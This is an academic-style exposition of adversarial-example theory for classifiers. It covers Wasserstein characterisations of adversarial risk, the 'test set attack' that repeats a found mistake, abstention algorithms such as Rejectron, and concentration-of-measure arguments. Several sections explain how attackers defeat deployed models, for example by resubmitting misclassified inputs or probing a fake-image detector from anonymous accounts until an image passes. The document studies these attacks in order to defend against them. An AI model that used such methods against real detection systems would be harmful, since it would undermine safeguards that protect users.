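Finally, the argument fails if developers use the attacked test set to select a model. If a team fixes 100 defended networks in advance, attacks each one on the same 10,000 images and reports the best, adding up the 100 failure probabilities widens the margin from 1.4 to 2.0 points. This calculation doesn't apply if the team designs each network after seeing the previous results, because the later networks then depend on the test set.

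### The worst shift within a distance

The attack distribution depends on the attack, but the adversarial risk covers every attack within U(x). We can write this risk as the highest standard risk over a set of distributions near P, given a way to measure the distance between distributions.

Wasserstein distances measure how far we have to move probability to turn one distribution into another. A transport plan specifies where the probability at each point goes. The 1-Wasserstein distance W₁ is the smallest average distance of any plan. The ∞-Wasserstein distance W∞ is the smallest maximum distance, ignoring moves with total probability zero. For example, if every even number moves up by 1, W∞ between the old and new distributions is 1. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, define W∞ as the limit of a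 family of distances that give increasing weight to the longest moves.

Now let U(x) be the ball of radius ε around x, and allow plans to move inputs only, so that each input keeps its original label. Zhu and colleagues prove that

R_adv(f) = sup { R_Q(f) : W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε }

Here Q ranges over all distributions within ε of P, and sup is the least upper bound of their risks. The proof has two directions.

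We can show that some Q reaches the adversarial risk by constructing an attack. For each pair (x, y), the attack moves x to a point in the ball around x that f does not classify as y, if one exists, and otherwise leaves x unchanged. No input moves further than ε, so the resulting distribution Q is within ε of P. The classifier errs on an attacked pair exactly when the original pair counts towards the adversarial risk, so its error probability under Q equals the adversarial risk.

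The error rate of f under any distribution Q within ε of P is at most R_adv(f). Some transport plan from P to Q moves no input further than ε. Whenever f errs on a moved input x′, that x′ lies in the ball around its original x, so the original pair counts towards the adversarial risk.

The proof needs some technical conditions, such as the attack assigning probabilities properly. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves the equality for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values, including the 0-or-1 score used here.

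Because of this equality, both sides of the dispute can be describing the same situation. On the right-hand side, the loss is the ordinary one, but the inputs no longer come from P. On the left-hand side, the inputs still come from P, and the attacker's search is part of the loss. Whether we say that the attack violates identical distribution therefore depends on whether we treat that search as part of the loss or as a change in the input distribution.

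*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of methods that choose a model by its worst performance over a set of distributions, gives the same equality for expected losses and uses it to link these methods to adversarial training. When the training sample replaces P, the equality implies that robust empirical risk minimisation picks the classifier with the lowest worst-case risk over all distributions within ε of the sample. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) notes that the literature on robust optimisation usually centres the set of distributions on the sample, whereas the adversarial risk centres it on P. The equality holds for either centre, but showing that the two worst-case risks are close requires a generalisation bound.

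*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) applies the equality to the opposite situation, in which an attacker perturbs the training inputs and the test inputs are natural. Distance is symmetric, so if the perturbed distribution is within ε of P, then P is within ε of the perturbed distribution. The classifier's standard risk on natural inputs is therefore at most its adversarial risk on perturbed ones, and adversarial training on the perturbed data lowers this upper bound. This assumes that the perturbed training data have an underlying distribution. An attacker who chooses all the perturbations jointly could make the examples depend on each other, and the usual bounds would then not apply.

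### Limiting the average move instead of the longest

Limiting W₁ instead of W∞ gives the attacker more freedom. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* proves that the worst risk within a given W∞ distance is at most the worst risk within the same distance measured by the average-based versions. For the perfect threshold classifier, the worst risk is 0.10 when W∞ is limited to 0.05. If only the average move has to stay within 0.05, the attacker can leave most inputs alone and move only those near the threshold. Moving every input within a distance t of 0.5 across it makes the average move over all inputs t². This reaches 0.05 when t is about 0.22, so the worst risk is about 0.45.

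A limit on the average move still gives a useful bound for a robust classifier. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) proves, for a shifted distribution at Wasserstein distance μ from the original and any radius r above zero, that

risk after the shift ≤ adversarial risk at radius r + μ/r

If inputs move by μ on average, at most a fraction μ/r of them move further than r. Any error on an input that moves by r or less is already counted in the adversarial risk at radius r. The error rate after the move is therefore at most the adversarial risk at r plus μ/r. For example, suppose the inputs to the perfect threshold classifier drift by 0.001 on average and keep their labels. At r = 0.02 the adversarial risk is 0.04 and μ/r is 0.05, so the error rate after the drift is at most 0.09. The worst drift of this size gives an error rate of about 0.063. The classifier's standard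 risk of zero is not enough to establish such a limit, because the parity classifier also has zero standard risk and misclassifies every input when each one moves by 1.

### Fixed shifts and shifts that depend on the classifier

If Q is fixed before training, a learner can collect examples from Q and apply the standard theory with Q in place of P. Goodfellow describes this as a game in which the attacker moves first. The defender trains on the attacks and usually wins. His example is the text CAPTCHA, a distorted word that website visitors type to prove they are human. Its designers choose the distortion first, and machine-learning models trained on it have been able to read these CAPTCHAs since 2013.

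In most work on adversarial examples, the defender moves first and Q depends on f. In the earlier example, the inputs are uniform and the true threshold is 0.5. If someone adds 0.05 to every input and keeps the labels, a learner that trains on the shifted data can place its threshold at 0.55 and make no errors. An attacker who sees this threshold will subtract 0.05 instead. All inputs that started between 0.5 and 0.6 then fall below 0.55, and the error rate is 10%. If the learner moves its threshold to 0.45, the attacker can add 0.05 and cause errors on the inputs between 0.4 and 0.5. Each retraining produces a new classifier with a new attack distribution, so a low error rate on the previous distribution doesn't guarantee a low error rate on the new one. Goodfellow considers this adaptive attacker the main reason the problem remains unsolved.

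A fixed shift can be equally harmful if it mixes the classes. In this example, certain pairs of inputs keep every classifier's adversarial risk at 0.10 or more. An attacker can move both members of each pair to their midpoint without looking at any classifier, and training on the shifted data cannot lower the error rate below 10%. The attacker's knowledge of f matters when a robust classifier exists but the learner hasn't found it, or when different classifiers fail under different shifts.

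### Why bounds based on total variation give no protection

Domain adaptation is the study of learners that train on one distribution and make predictions on another. Its simplest bound uses the total variation distance, TV(P, Q), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. "The classifier errs" is one such event, so

R_Q(f) ≤ R(f) + TV(P, Q)

When every even number moves up by 1, the probability of an even number falls from 1 to 0. The total variation distance between the original and shifted distributions is therefore 1, and the bound only limits the error rate to 100%. Moving each number by a thousandth would also give a distance of 1, because total variation doesn't measure how far the inputs move. After the shift by 1, the threshold classifier makes no errors, while the parity classifier misclassifies every input. Both classifiers have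 the same standard risk and the same total variation distance applies to both, so any bound based on these two quantities alone is the same for both.

Smooth distributions have the same problem in high dimensions. In Suggala and colleagues' example with a million irrelevant features, the attack changes each feature by 0.018 standard deviations. If the features are independent and normally distributed, the combined shift is 18 standard deviations in the direction of the attack. The original and shifted distributions then hardly overlap, so their total variation distance is very close to 1.

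An attack that greatly raises a classifier's error rate must also greatly shift the data distribution. If the error rate is 2% under the original distribution P and 100% under the perturbed distribution Q, the two distributions differ by 98 percentage points on the event that the classifier errs, so their total variation distance is at least 0.98. Adding this distance to the error under P gives a valid upper bound on the error under Q, but the bound is uninformative against such an attack because it allows an error rate of 100%.

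Finer bounds in domain adaptation compare P and Q only on the sets where two members of the hypothesis class H disagree. Call the largest difference on such a set D, and let λ be the lowest sum of the two risks that a single member of H can achieve. Then

R_Q(f) ≤ R(f) + D + λ

D can be much smaller than the total variation distance, because it ignores differences that no two classifiers in H can detect. But for the inequality to hold against the attack above, D + λ must be at least 0.98, so either D is large or no classifier in H has low error on both distributions. Estimating D also requires examples from the attack distribution, and since attacked examples keep their labels, we could measure the error rate on them directly.

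*Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that some researchers interpret adversarial examples as covariate shift, a change in the inputs that should not affect the output, such as a change in the brightness of all test images. It also reports that common techniques against covariate shift in deep networks do not help against adversarial examples. One classical remedy gives more weight to training examples that are likely under the new distribution, Q. It fails for the same reason as the bound. If Q puts all its probability on odd numbers, no weighting of a sample of even numbers can represent it.

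### Whether there is a problem without an adversary

In *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2022) argues that designers need to defend against adversarial examples only if they assume an adversary. His main example is a camera system that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway. Training minimises the expected loss on examples assumed to be i.i.d., and carefully constructed inputs violate that assumption. If real images are i.i.d., he reasons, adversarial examples "will not occur naturally, or only with minimal likelihood".

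If the images in use come from P, this conclusion follows from the definition of standard risk. Errors of all kinds, including those an attacker would look for, together occur at the rate R(f). A low rate can still mean frequent errors. A classifier with a standard risk of 3.2% that processes 30 camera frames a second errs about once a second on average.

The weak point is the assumption that the images come from P. Schölkopf and colleagues list shifts that arise without an attacker, such as camera blur, noise, image compression and new viewpoints. They also cite a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that was less accurate in clinics in Thailand because of socio-economic factors. Schölkopf mentions that a vision system may fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Valentin's certification scheme addresses unfamiliar inputs separately from adversarial attacks, using a detector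 that runs while the system is in use.

Ordinary shifts can be far less harmful than the worst one. By the Wasserstein equality, a natural change that moves no input further than ε can produce any error rate up to the adversarial risk, depending on its direction. Random noise about as large as Szegedy and colleagues' alterations raised their network's error only from 2% to 2.2%, which supports Valentin for unstructured noise. But a new camera may change every image in the same direction, and the random noise result doesn't show how that would affect the error.

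Schmidt and colleagues analyse a theoretical model in which each class forms a Gaussian cloud of points, and applying the same perturbation to every point in a class defeats any classifier learned from too few examples. Their argument also works if the perturbation shifts the centres of the clouds and nobody alters individual inputs. The shift has to be unfavourable, and their theorem gives no reason to expect such a shift to occur naturally. But the theorem does show that the harm doesn't require someone to inspect each input and search for an error.

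Whether an input counts as natural or adversarial can also depend on intention alone. Goodfellow calls his photograph of an apple in a mesh bag an adversarial example because he looked for a context that would cause the model to make an error. A shopper could take the same picture without that aim, and the model would make the same error.

A shift can depend on the classifier even when nobody is trying to make it fail. Schölkopf and colleagues describe a system that uses features such as debts and address to predict whether people will repay a loan. Applicants who want a better score can pay off debts, which probably makes repayment more likely, or move to a richer neighbourhood, which probably does not. The distribution of applicants therefore changes in response to the system, and some of the changes make its predictions worse. They suggest that a system would be more robust to this behaviour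 if it used only features that causally affect repayment.

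## Whether attackers break the "independent" half, and guarantees that survive

In the attacks described so far, each attacked input starts as an independent draw from P. A real attacker can instead find one input that the classifier gets wrong and send it repeatedly. Goodfellow drew attention to this "test set attack" in his 2018 lecture, and it is the main subject of the research agenda he published a year later.

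### One mistake, repeated

The attacker submits ordinary inputs until the classifier makes a mistake, then submits that input for every remaining query. If the classifier's standard risk is r, the first mistake takes 1/r queries on average. With m queries in all, Goodfellow puts the error rate at

(m − 1/r) / m

His example is a CIFAR-10 classifier with a standard risk of 2% and an attacker who has 10,000 queries. The attacker finds a mistake after about 50 queries and repeats it for the rest, which brings the overall error rate to about 99.5%.

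To hold the error rate at 5%, the formula requires a standard risk of about one in 10,000. Even this is too optimistic, because the formula assumes that every attacker waits the average time to find a mistake. At a standard risk of one in 10,000, an attacker with 10,000 queries has a 37% chance of finding no mistake, but one who finds a mistake early can cause thousands of errors. Averaged over all attacks, the error rate is about 37%. Keeping that average at 5% requires a standard risk of about one in 100,000. Goodfellow thinks that for many tasks the labels are too ambiguous for any classifier to reach even one in 10,000.

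The attack needs no perturbation. If U(x) contains only x, the adversarial risk equals the standard risk of 2%, yet the attack reaches 99.5%. A larger U(x) doesn't close the gap, because adversarial risk measures how many starting points an attacker could exploit, but not how often they can reuse one. Adversarial training and certified defences therefore don't stop the attack, and many of them raise r slightly, which shortens the search. An attacker who can also perturb inputs finds a mistake even sooner. Against Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which misclassified 53% of attacked images, such an attacker would need about two tries.

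Goodfellow classifies the test set attack as a violation of independence, but dependence alone can't raise a fixed classifier's expected error rate. If each query on its own has distribution P, it fails with probability r, and the expected share of errors is r however strongly the queries depend on each other. For example, if the classifier has a 2% error rate, someone who repeats one random input regardless of the outcome sees errors either every time or never, but the expected share is still 2%. The test set attack raises the error rate because the attacker looks at the answer before deciding what to repeat. Once the attacker finds a mistake, later queries repeat it instead of being drawn from P, so they are neither independent nor identically distributed. Still, every input originally came from P, and no single query looks unusual.

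### Who can mount the attack

Whether an attacker can search for a mistake depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Goodfellow considers a guarded building with face recognition at the door, and an intruder who wears patterned glasses designed to fool it. An intruder who keeps coming back in different glasses risks arrest. The adversarial risk is informative in this case because it is roughly the share of people who could get in with the right glasses. If the intruder can buy a copy of the system, they can test glasses at home without risking arrest.

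A detector of faked images is in a worse position. Even if it is right 99% of the time, a propagandist can upload fakes from anonymous accounts until one passes, then spread that image widely. The detector's approval would make the image more credible than it would be without a detector.

An attacker who needs one particular wrong label has to search longer, by a factor of roughly the number of labels. The CIFAR-10 classifier has ten labels, so this takes about 500 queries instead of 50. The simple attack hardly works on a speech recogniser, because the output is a whole sentence and there are so many possible sentences.

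### Lower error or a moving target

Gilmer and colleagues also described the attack in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). According to Goodfellow, they advise researchers to reduce the error rate on natural data and the total volume of inputs that cause errors. Goodfellow replies that for any r above zero, the error rate under attack approaches 100% as the number of queries grows. Randomising the answers doesn't remove the problem. If a classifier with fixed answer probabilities gives the right label less than half the time on some input, an attacker can repeat that input and cause errors more than half the time. A fixed rule for abstaining doesn't remove the problem either, because it lowers r but rarely to zero.

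He concludes that a deployed model has to keep changing. He demonstrates the idea with a classifier that stores every input it receives and abstains on any it has seen before. An attacker then gains nothing by resubmitting an input the model misclassified, and the error rate stays at or below r.

Goodfellow calls this defence impractical and lists its weaknesses. A mail filter would abstain on a legitimate message sent to two users. An attacker can add a little noise to each copy, and if the defence also rejects near-copies, the attacker can try other variations. An attacker with a private copy of the model can collect 10,000 different mistakes in advance and submit each one once, for an error rate of 100%. At a standard risk of 2%, finding that many mistakes takes about 500,000 ordinary inputs. Goodfellow hopes that unpredictable updates could make the private copy outdated, but he has no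 method for producing them.

Models that learn after deployment pose a deeper difficulty. Developers can test a frozen model thoroughly, but as Goodfellow admits, they can't yet verify in advance that a training procedure will keep producing good updates. The held-out guarantee doesn't cover those updates either, because it applies to a classifier fixed before the test.

Gilmer and colleagues' advice is more useful than Goodfellow's limiting argument implies, because real attackers don't have unlimited queries. With 100 queries, an attacker has an 87% chance of finding a mistake if the error rate r is 2%, but a 1% chance if r is one in 10,000. Goodfellow recommends limiting queries, which complements Gilmer and colleagues' advice, although an attacker with many accounts can get around a per-user limit.

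### Abstaining after seeing the test inputs

Goodfellow's objection to abstention applies to rules fixed before the attack. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the learner choose where to abstain after seeing the test inputs. In its setting, called PQ learning, the learner receives n labelled examples whose inputs come from P, and n unlabelled inputs from a test distribution Q. Q can be any distribution, however far from P. The true labelling rule c belongs to the hypothesis class H and is the same under P and Q.

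The learner returns a classifier f and a set S of inputs on which it will answer. Two probabilities measure its performance:

- the error rate on the test distribution, Pr[f(x) ≠ c(x) and x is in S] for x from Q
- the rate of needless abstention, Pr[x is not in S] for x from P

The goal is to make their sum at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The second probability uses P because no useful limit on abstentions under Q is possible. If every test input is unlike anything in the training data, the learner may have to abstain on all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the abstention rate under Q is at most the rate under P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. The simple bound from domain adaptation added that distance to the error rate, whereas here it enters only the bound on abstentions.

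No such guarantee is possible without abstention. If P always produces the same input, the training data contain only that input and its label, so a learner that must label any other input can only guess.

The learner also needs to see the test inputs. Suppose the true rule gives label 1 to an interval of the real line and 0 to everything else, and all 10,000 training inputs have label 0. The interval must lie in one of the gaps around the training inputs, but the learner can't tell which. If it had to choose S before seeing the test inputs, it would have to abstain almost everywhere or risk an attacker placing every test input inside the interval. Once it sees 10,000 test inputs, it can abstain on every gap that contains more than 100 of them and answer 0 elsewhere. It then errs on at most 100 test inputs, or 1%. Fewer than 100 gaps can contain that many, and an average gap has a probability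 of about one in 10,000 under P, so the learner needlessly abstains on about 1% of ordinary inputs. An attacker who fills the widest gaps can raise this to about 5.6%.

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class of finite VC dimension d:

1. Choose a classifier f in H that makes no errors on the training sample.
2. Look for another classifier g in H that agrees with f on every training input but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, not counting those already rejected.
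3. If such a g exists, reject every input on which f and g disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The error rate on the test inputs is at most ε because the true rule c is a candidate for g. Both c and f fit the training labels, so they agree on the training inputs. If f were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, c would disagree with f on those inputs and the search would continue.

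Needless abstentions are rare because S is simple and contains all n training inputs. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds, and none rejects a training input. At most 1/ε + 1 classifiers from H therefore determine S, and a set this simple is unlikely to contain every training input yet miss more than about d log(n)/(εn) of P. Lowering ε reduces errors but raises this bound on needless abstentions. The error and abstention bounds are equal when ε is about √(d log(n)/n).

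The theorem gives an error rate of at most 2ε and needless abstention of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, for

ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

For a class of VC dimension 10 and a million inputs of each kind, these limits are 6.8% and 3.4% at 95% confidence. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes no learner can guarantee limits smaller than order √(d/n). For those classes, a learner needs about d/ε² labelled examples to reach a limit of ε, as many as in the agnostic setting, even though the labels contain no noise.

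How often Rejectron abstains under attack depends on H. In the earlier example, P produces even numbers and the attacker submits odd ones. If H contains both the threshold classifier and the parity classifier, these two agree on all the training data and disagree on every odd number, so Rejectron abstains on the whole attack. If H contains only thresholds and the sample includes 48 and 50, 49 is the only odd number whose label is in doubt. Rejectron labels the others correctly and abstains on 49 if 49 makes up more than a fraction ε of the test inputs.

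### Arbitrary test sets

PQ learning still assumes independent draws from Q, and Q can't depend on the training sample or on f. Goldwasser and colleagues drop both conditions in a transductive version, whose guarantee covers one particular test set and not future draws. The test set starts as n inputs drawn from P. An attacker who knows the training sample, the classifier f and the algorithm can then replace any number of them with any inputs. With high probability, Rejectron errs on at most a fraction ε of the resulting test set and rejects at most a fraction ε of the original n inputs, which include all those the attacker left unchanged. Here ε is √(2d log₂(2n)/n) plus a small term for the confidence.

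This guarantee covers the test set attack. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, ε is about 17%. Copies of one mistake that make up 99.5% of the test set far exceed that fraction, so the learner must abstain on them. But if an attacker makes fewer than about 1,700 copies, the learner may still misclassify them. The guarantee also requires the test inputs to arrive together, so it suits an image host that checks the day's uploads every night better than a car that must react at once. A large training set can't make up for a small test set, because in the worst case the sum of the two rates is at least on the order of √(d/k), where k is the size of the smaller set.

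In an experiment with handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues built a test set of 48,000 images. Half were ordinary letters. The other half came from eight letters that a classifier had misread, each copied 3,000 times with one pixel changed imperceptibly. SelectiveNet, a neural network that uses only training data to learn when to abstain, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 77% on this test set. A simplified version of Rejectron achieved low error with few needless rejections. It trains a second model to tell training images from test images and rejects those that are clearly test images. The attacker did not adapt to the second model, and the theorem does not cover this simplified version.

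The main restriction is that H must contain the true rule. If the best rule in H has an error rate of up to η on both distributions, no learner can guarantee that the error rate and the rate of needless abstention both stay below √(η/8), which is 5% for η = 2%. The bounds, like the ordinary VC bound, are also uninformative for deep networks that can fit any labelling of their training set.

### Inputs inserted into a stream

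Many systems have to answer each input before the next one arrives. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, study a stream of T inputs. In each round, an adversary either allows a random draw from P or inserts an input of their own. The learner answers or abstains, then sees the true label, but never finds out which inputs the adversary inserted. Every wrong answer counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the input came from P. The adversary can insert any number of inputs but can't falsify labels.

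A learner that had to answer every time could be wrong every time. Suppose the true rule is a threshold somewhere between 0 and 1. The adversary always submits the midpoint of the interval that could still contain the threshold, and the true label is always the one the learner didn't choose. The interval halves each time but never vanishes, so the mistakes never end, even though thresholds have a VC dimension of only 1. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the number of mistakes an adversary can force in this way, and for thresholds it is infinite.

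Abstention solves the problem easily if the learner knows P. Let ρ be the probability that a natural input falls in the interval of doubt. An input in that interval splits it in two, and its label shows which part contains the threshold. While ρ is at least 1/T, the learner predicts the label that, if correct, would leave the part where natural inputs are more likely to fall, so each mistake at least halves ρ. Once ρ is below 1/T, it abstains on everything in the interval. Over T = 10,000 rounds, it makes at most 14 mistakes and needlessly abstains less than once on average, no matter how many inputs the adversary inserts.

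For a general class, the learner tracks the probability that the classifiers still consistent with the labels can label k random inputs in every possible way. Goel and colleagues work through the values of k one after another, starting from the VC dimension d, and make on the order of d² log T mistakes. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, combine all these probabilities into one weighted sum:

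Θ = 1 + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + β^d ρ_d

Here ρₖ is the probability for k inputs, and β is a number the learner chooses. For each new input, the learner computes what Θ would become under each label. If both values exceed three quarters of the current Θ, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value, so a mistake leaves Θ at no more than three quarters of its previous value. Since Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, the number of mistakes is at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3).

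The learner abstains only if the new input can join many of the groups of inputs that the remaining classifiers can still label in every possible way. For a natural input, these enlarged groups already appear in Θ with a weight β times as large, so on average they account for at most a fraction 1/β of Θ. The learner therefore abstains on a natural input with probability at most 2/β. With β = T, d = 10 and a million rounds, it makes at most 480 mistakes and needlessly abstains at most twice on average.

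If the learner doesn't know P, it can't simply estimate these probabilities from the stream, because the adversary can distort any frequency by inserting copies. Blanchard and colleagues credit Edelman and Goel (2026) with an argument that shows what this ignorance costs. Divide the stream into L blocks of b inputs, each from a different distribution. Only one block is natural, and the learner has no way to tell which. Suppose that any answer has a probability of about 1/b of being wrong. Answering every time leads to about L mistakes. Abstaining every time costs b needless abstentions, one for each input in the natural block. Since L × b = T, at least one of these costs is √T or more. This table gives the known guarantees, leaving out constant factors except in the second row:

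| What the learner knows | Result | Mistakes | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Goel and colleagues | d² log T | d |
| P | Blanchard and colleagues | d ln(1 + T)/ln(4/3) | 2 |
| Not P, inserted inputs fixed in advance | Yu and Blanchard (2026) | T^(3/4) | d² (log T)^(5/3) T^(3/4) |
| Not P, inserted inputs fixed in advance | Blanchard and colleagues | √(dT) | √(dT) |

The bound in the last row is the best possible up to a constant factor. A learner can also allow more mistakes in exchange for fewer needless abstentions, or the reverse, with about T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) needless abstentions for any α from 0 to 1. The natural inputs need not be independent draws, because the guarantee still holds if the adversary chooses them too, provided they arrive in random order.

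An adversary who reacts to earlier rounds is harder to handle when P is unknown. Blanchard and colleagues come close to the same tradeoff for classes that satisfy a further condition, as linear classifiers do. But their bound for linear classifiers with p features includes an extra term of order p⁵ log⁵ T. With ten features, p⁵ alone is 100,000, so the bound is of little use for streams of realistic length.

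These learners are what Goodfellow calls dynamic models, and repeating a mistake does them little harm because they see the correct label after the first one. Few deployed systems get such prompt feedback. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that predicts which way a program will branch and soon receives the answer. They also give an algorithm that sees the label only when it answers, and it performs similarly if the inserted inputs are fixed in advance. Like PQ learning, the basic model requires that H contain the true rule, but the thesis *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) extends it to noisy labels.

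All these guarantees allow the learner to abstain on every input an attacker supplies. That is acceptable for a spam filter that treats doubtful messages as spam, or for a diagnostic system that can refer a patient to a doctor. A system that must always answer needs some restriction on the attacker, such as a known perturbation set around inputs drawn from P. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) proves that, with that restriction, a learner that never abstains can reach low adversarial risk in the realisable setting for any class of finite VC dimension.

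## Why a low error rate permits errors near most inputs

A low standard risk limits the probability of the error set, the inputs that a classifier gets wrong, but not where those inputs lie. We built the parity classifier to have an error next to every input, but for some high-dimensional distributions, every classifier with a noticeable error rate has errors close to almost every input. This is because, under such a distribution, any set that holds 1% of the probability lies close to almost every input, whatever the set's shape.

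### Concentration of measure

A distribution is concentrated if every set with at least half of the probability lies within a short distance of nearly all inputs. The standard Gaussian distribution in n dimensions, whose coordinates are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is the best-known example. Let Φ(t) be the probability that one such variable is below t. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, state the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If an error set has probability μ, the points within distance r of it have probability at least

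Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r)

An isoperimetric inequality identifies which sets of equal probability gain the least when we add a margin around them. Under a Gaussian distribution, these are half-spaces, which contain everything on one side of a flat boundary. For example, the inputs whose first coordinate is below Φ⁻¹(μ) form a half-space with probability μ. Adding a margin of r moves its boundary to Φ⁻¹(μ) + r, so the formula is exact in this case.

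Suppose that inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, and that a classifier errs on 1% of them. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 4.65. A typical input has length √3072, or about 55. A change of about 4% of that length is therefore enough to reach an error from at least half of the inputs, and 8% is enough for nearly all.

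The dimension does not appear in the inequality. It matters only because the length of a typical input grows as coordinates are added. In three dimensions a typical input has length 1.7, so a change of 2.33 would be larger than the input.

The distance within which half of the inputs have an error grows slowly as the error rate falls. Doubling it from 2.33 to 4.65 requires reducing the error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000. The distance is finite unless the classifier makes no errors, because Φ⁻¹(μ) tends to minus infinity only as μ tends to zero.

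These distances are in the L2 norm, and the inequality doesn't guarantee that the change to each coordinate is small. If the boundary of the error set depends equally on all 3,072 coordinates, an attacker can cover a distance of 2.33 by changing each one by 0.04. If it depends on only one coordinate, the attacker has to change that coordinate by 2.33.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a task whose geometry is known exactly. Each input lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and its label is the sphere it lies on. A classifier that separates inputs by whether their distance from the centre is above or below 1.15 is always right, even when an attacker moves an input by less than 0.15.

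A neural network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million random points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack then searched for errors by moving only along the sphere, so the true label couldn't change. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues prove that, for any classifier with error rate μ, the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error on it is at most of order Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. As in the Gaussian case, this distance is largest when the errors fill a region cut off by a flat boundary. If we use this expression as an estimate, an error rate of 1% gives an average distance of about 0.10 in 500 dimensions. Zero errors on ten million test points from the inner sphere imply, with 95% confidence, that the network's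 error rate there is below about three in ten million. At that rate, the estimated distance is still only about 0.22.

They also trained 60 networks, using three architectures and five training set sizes, and compared error rates with distances during training. All the distances were close to the largest the theorem allows. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters followed nearly the same curve as a much simpler one. On this task, then, changing the architecture doesn't make a network more robust unless it also lowers the error rate.

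The simpler network shows how a classifier can be so accurate and still have errors. After a rotation of the coordinates, it assigns an input z to the outer sphere if

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1

The model classifies every point correctly if all its coefficients lie between 1/1.3², which is about 0.59, and 1. It met this condition after training on 50 million points. When it was trained on only one million, most of its coefficients fell outside the range, but it still made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point has many coordinates of similar size, so the effects of coefficients that are too large and too small average out. Errors occur at unusual points that lie mostly along the axes with wrong coefficients. Both versions would get the same score on a held-out test of any practical size, although only the one trained on one million points has adversarial examples.

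In another run, Gilmer and colleagues started this network from a perfect solution and trained it further. Its average loss fell, but its worst-case loss rose, and an attack could find errors after 1,000 steps. The training objective averages the loss over random points, so it can improve while the network starts to misclassify a few rare points.

Robust classification is still possible on this task. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that makes almost no errors on natural or attacked points after training on a modest sample. The method uses the distances between training points, which are predictable in many dimensions. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are nearly always about r√2 apart, which is 1.41 on the inner sphere and 1.84 on the outer one. A random point on one sphere is about 1.64 from a random point on the other. Copying the label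 of the nearest training point fails because points on the outer sphere are usually closer to the inner sphere's points than to each other.

### Errors in random noise

Natural images do not follow a Gaussian distribution, but copies of one image with Gaussian noise added do. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this to relate adversarial examples to errors on noisy images. Take an image that the classifier gets right, and add independent noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value. If the decision boundary is flat and the classifier errs on a fraction μ of the noisy copies, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

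−σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.23. In 3,072 dimensions the noise typically has length 5.54, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer to the input than a typical noisy copy is.

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel spreads its length across all directions, so it moves the image by only about σ in any one of them. An attacker can put the whole length into the direction of the boundary. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so the noise is typically about 28σ long. If a flat boundary is 5σ away, the noise crosses it in about one sample in 3.5 million, but an attack of length 28σ crosses it every time. This could explain why random noise barely affected Szegedy and colleagues' network, while chosen changes of about the same size always fooled it.

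Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the formula, with errors further away than predicted.

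In one ImageNet example, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack that could use any wrong label found an error at only 0.024. Errors that are common in noise therefore show that some adversarial example is near, but a much nearer one may have a label that the network rarely gives to noisy copies.

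We don't need to assume a flat boundary if we start from a noisy copy instead of the original image. Noisy copies follow a Gaussian distribution, so the isoperimetric inequality applies to any classifier. If the error rate in noise is μ, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The five networks that Ford and colleagues examined came close to this limit, so they could become much more robust around noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise. Attackers usually start from clean images, however, and for those the evidence is that measurements agree with the formula. An adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception, as it became more robust to small perturbations without becoming more accurate in noise.

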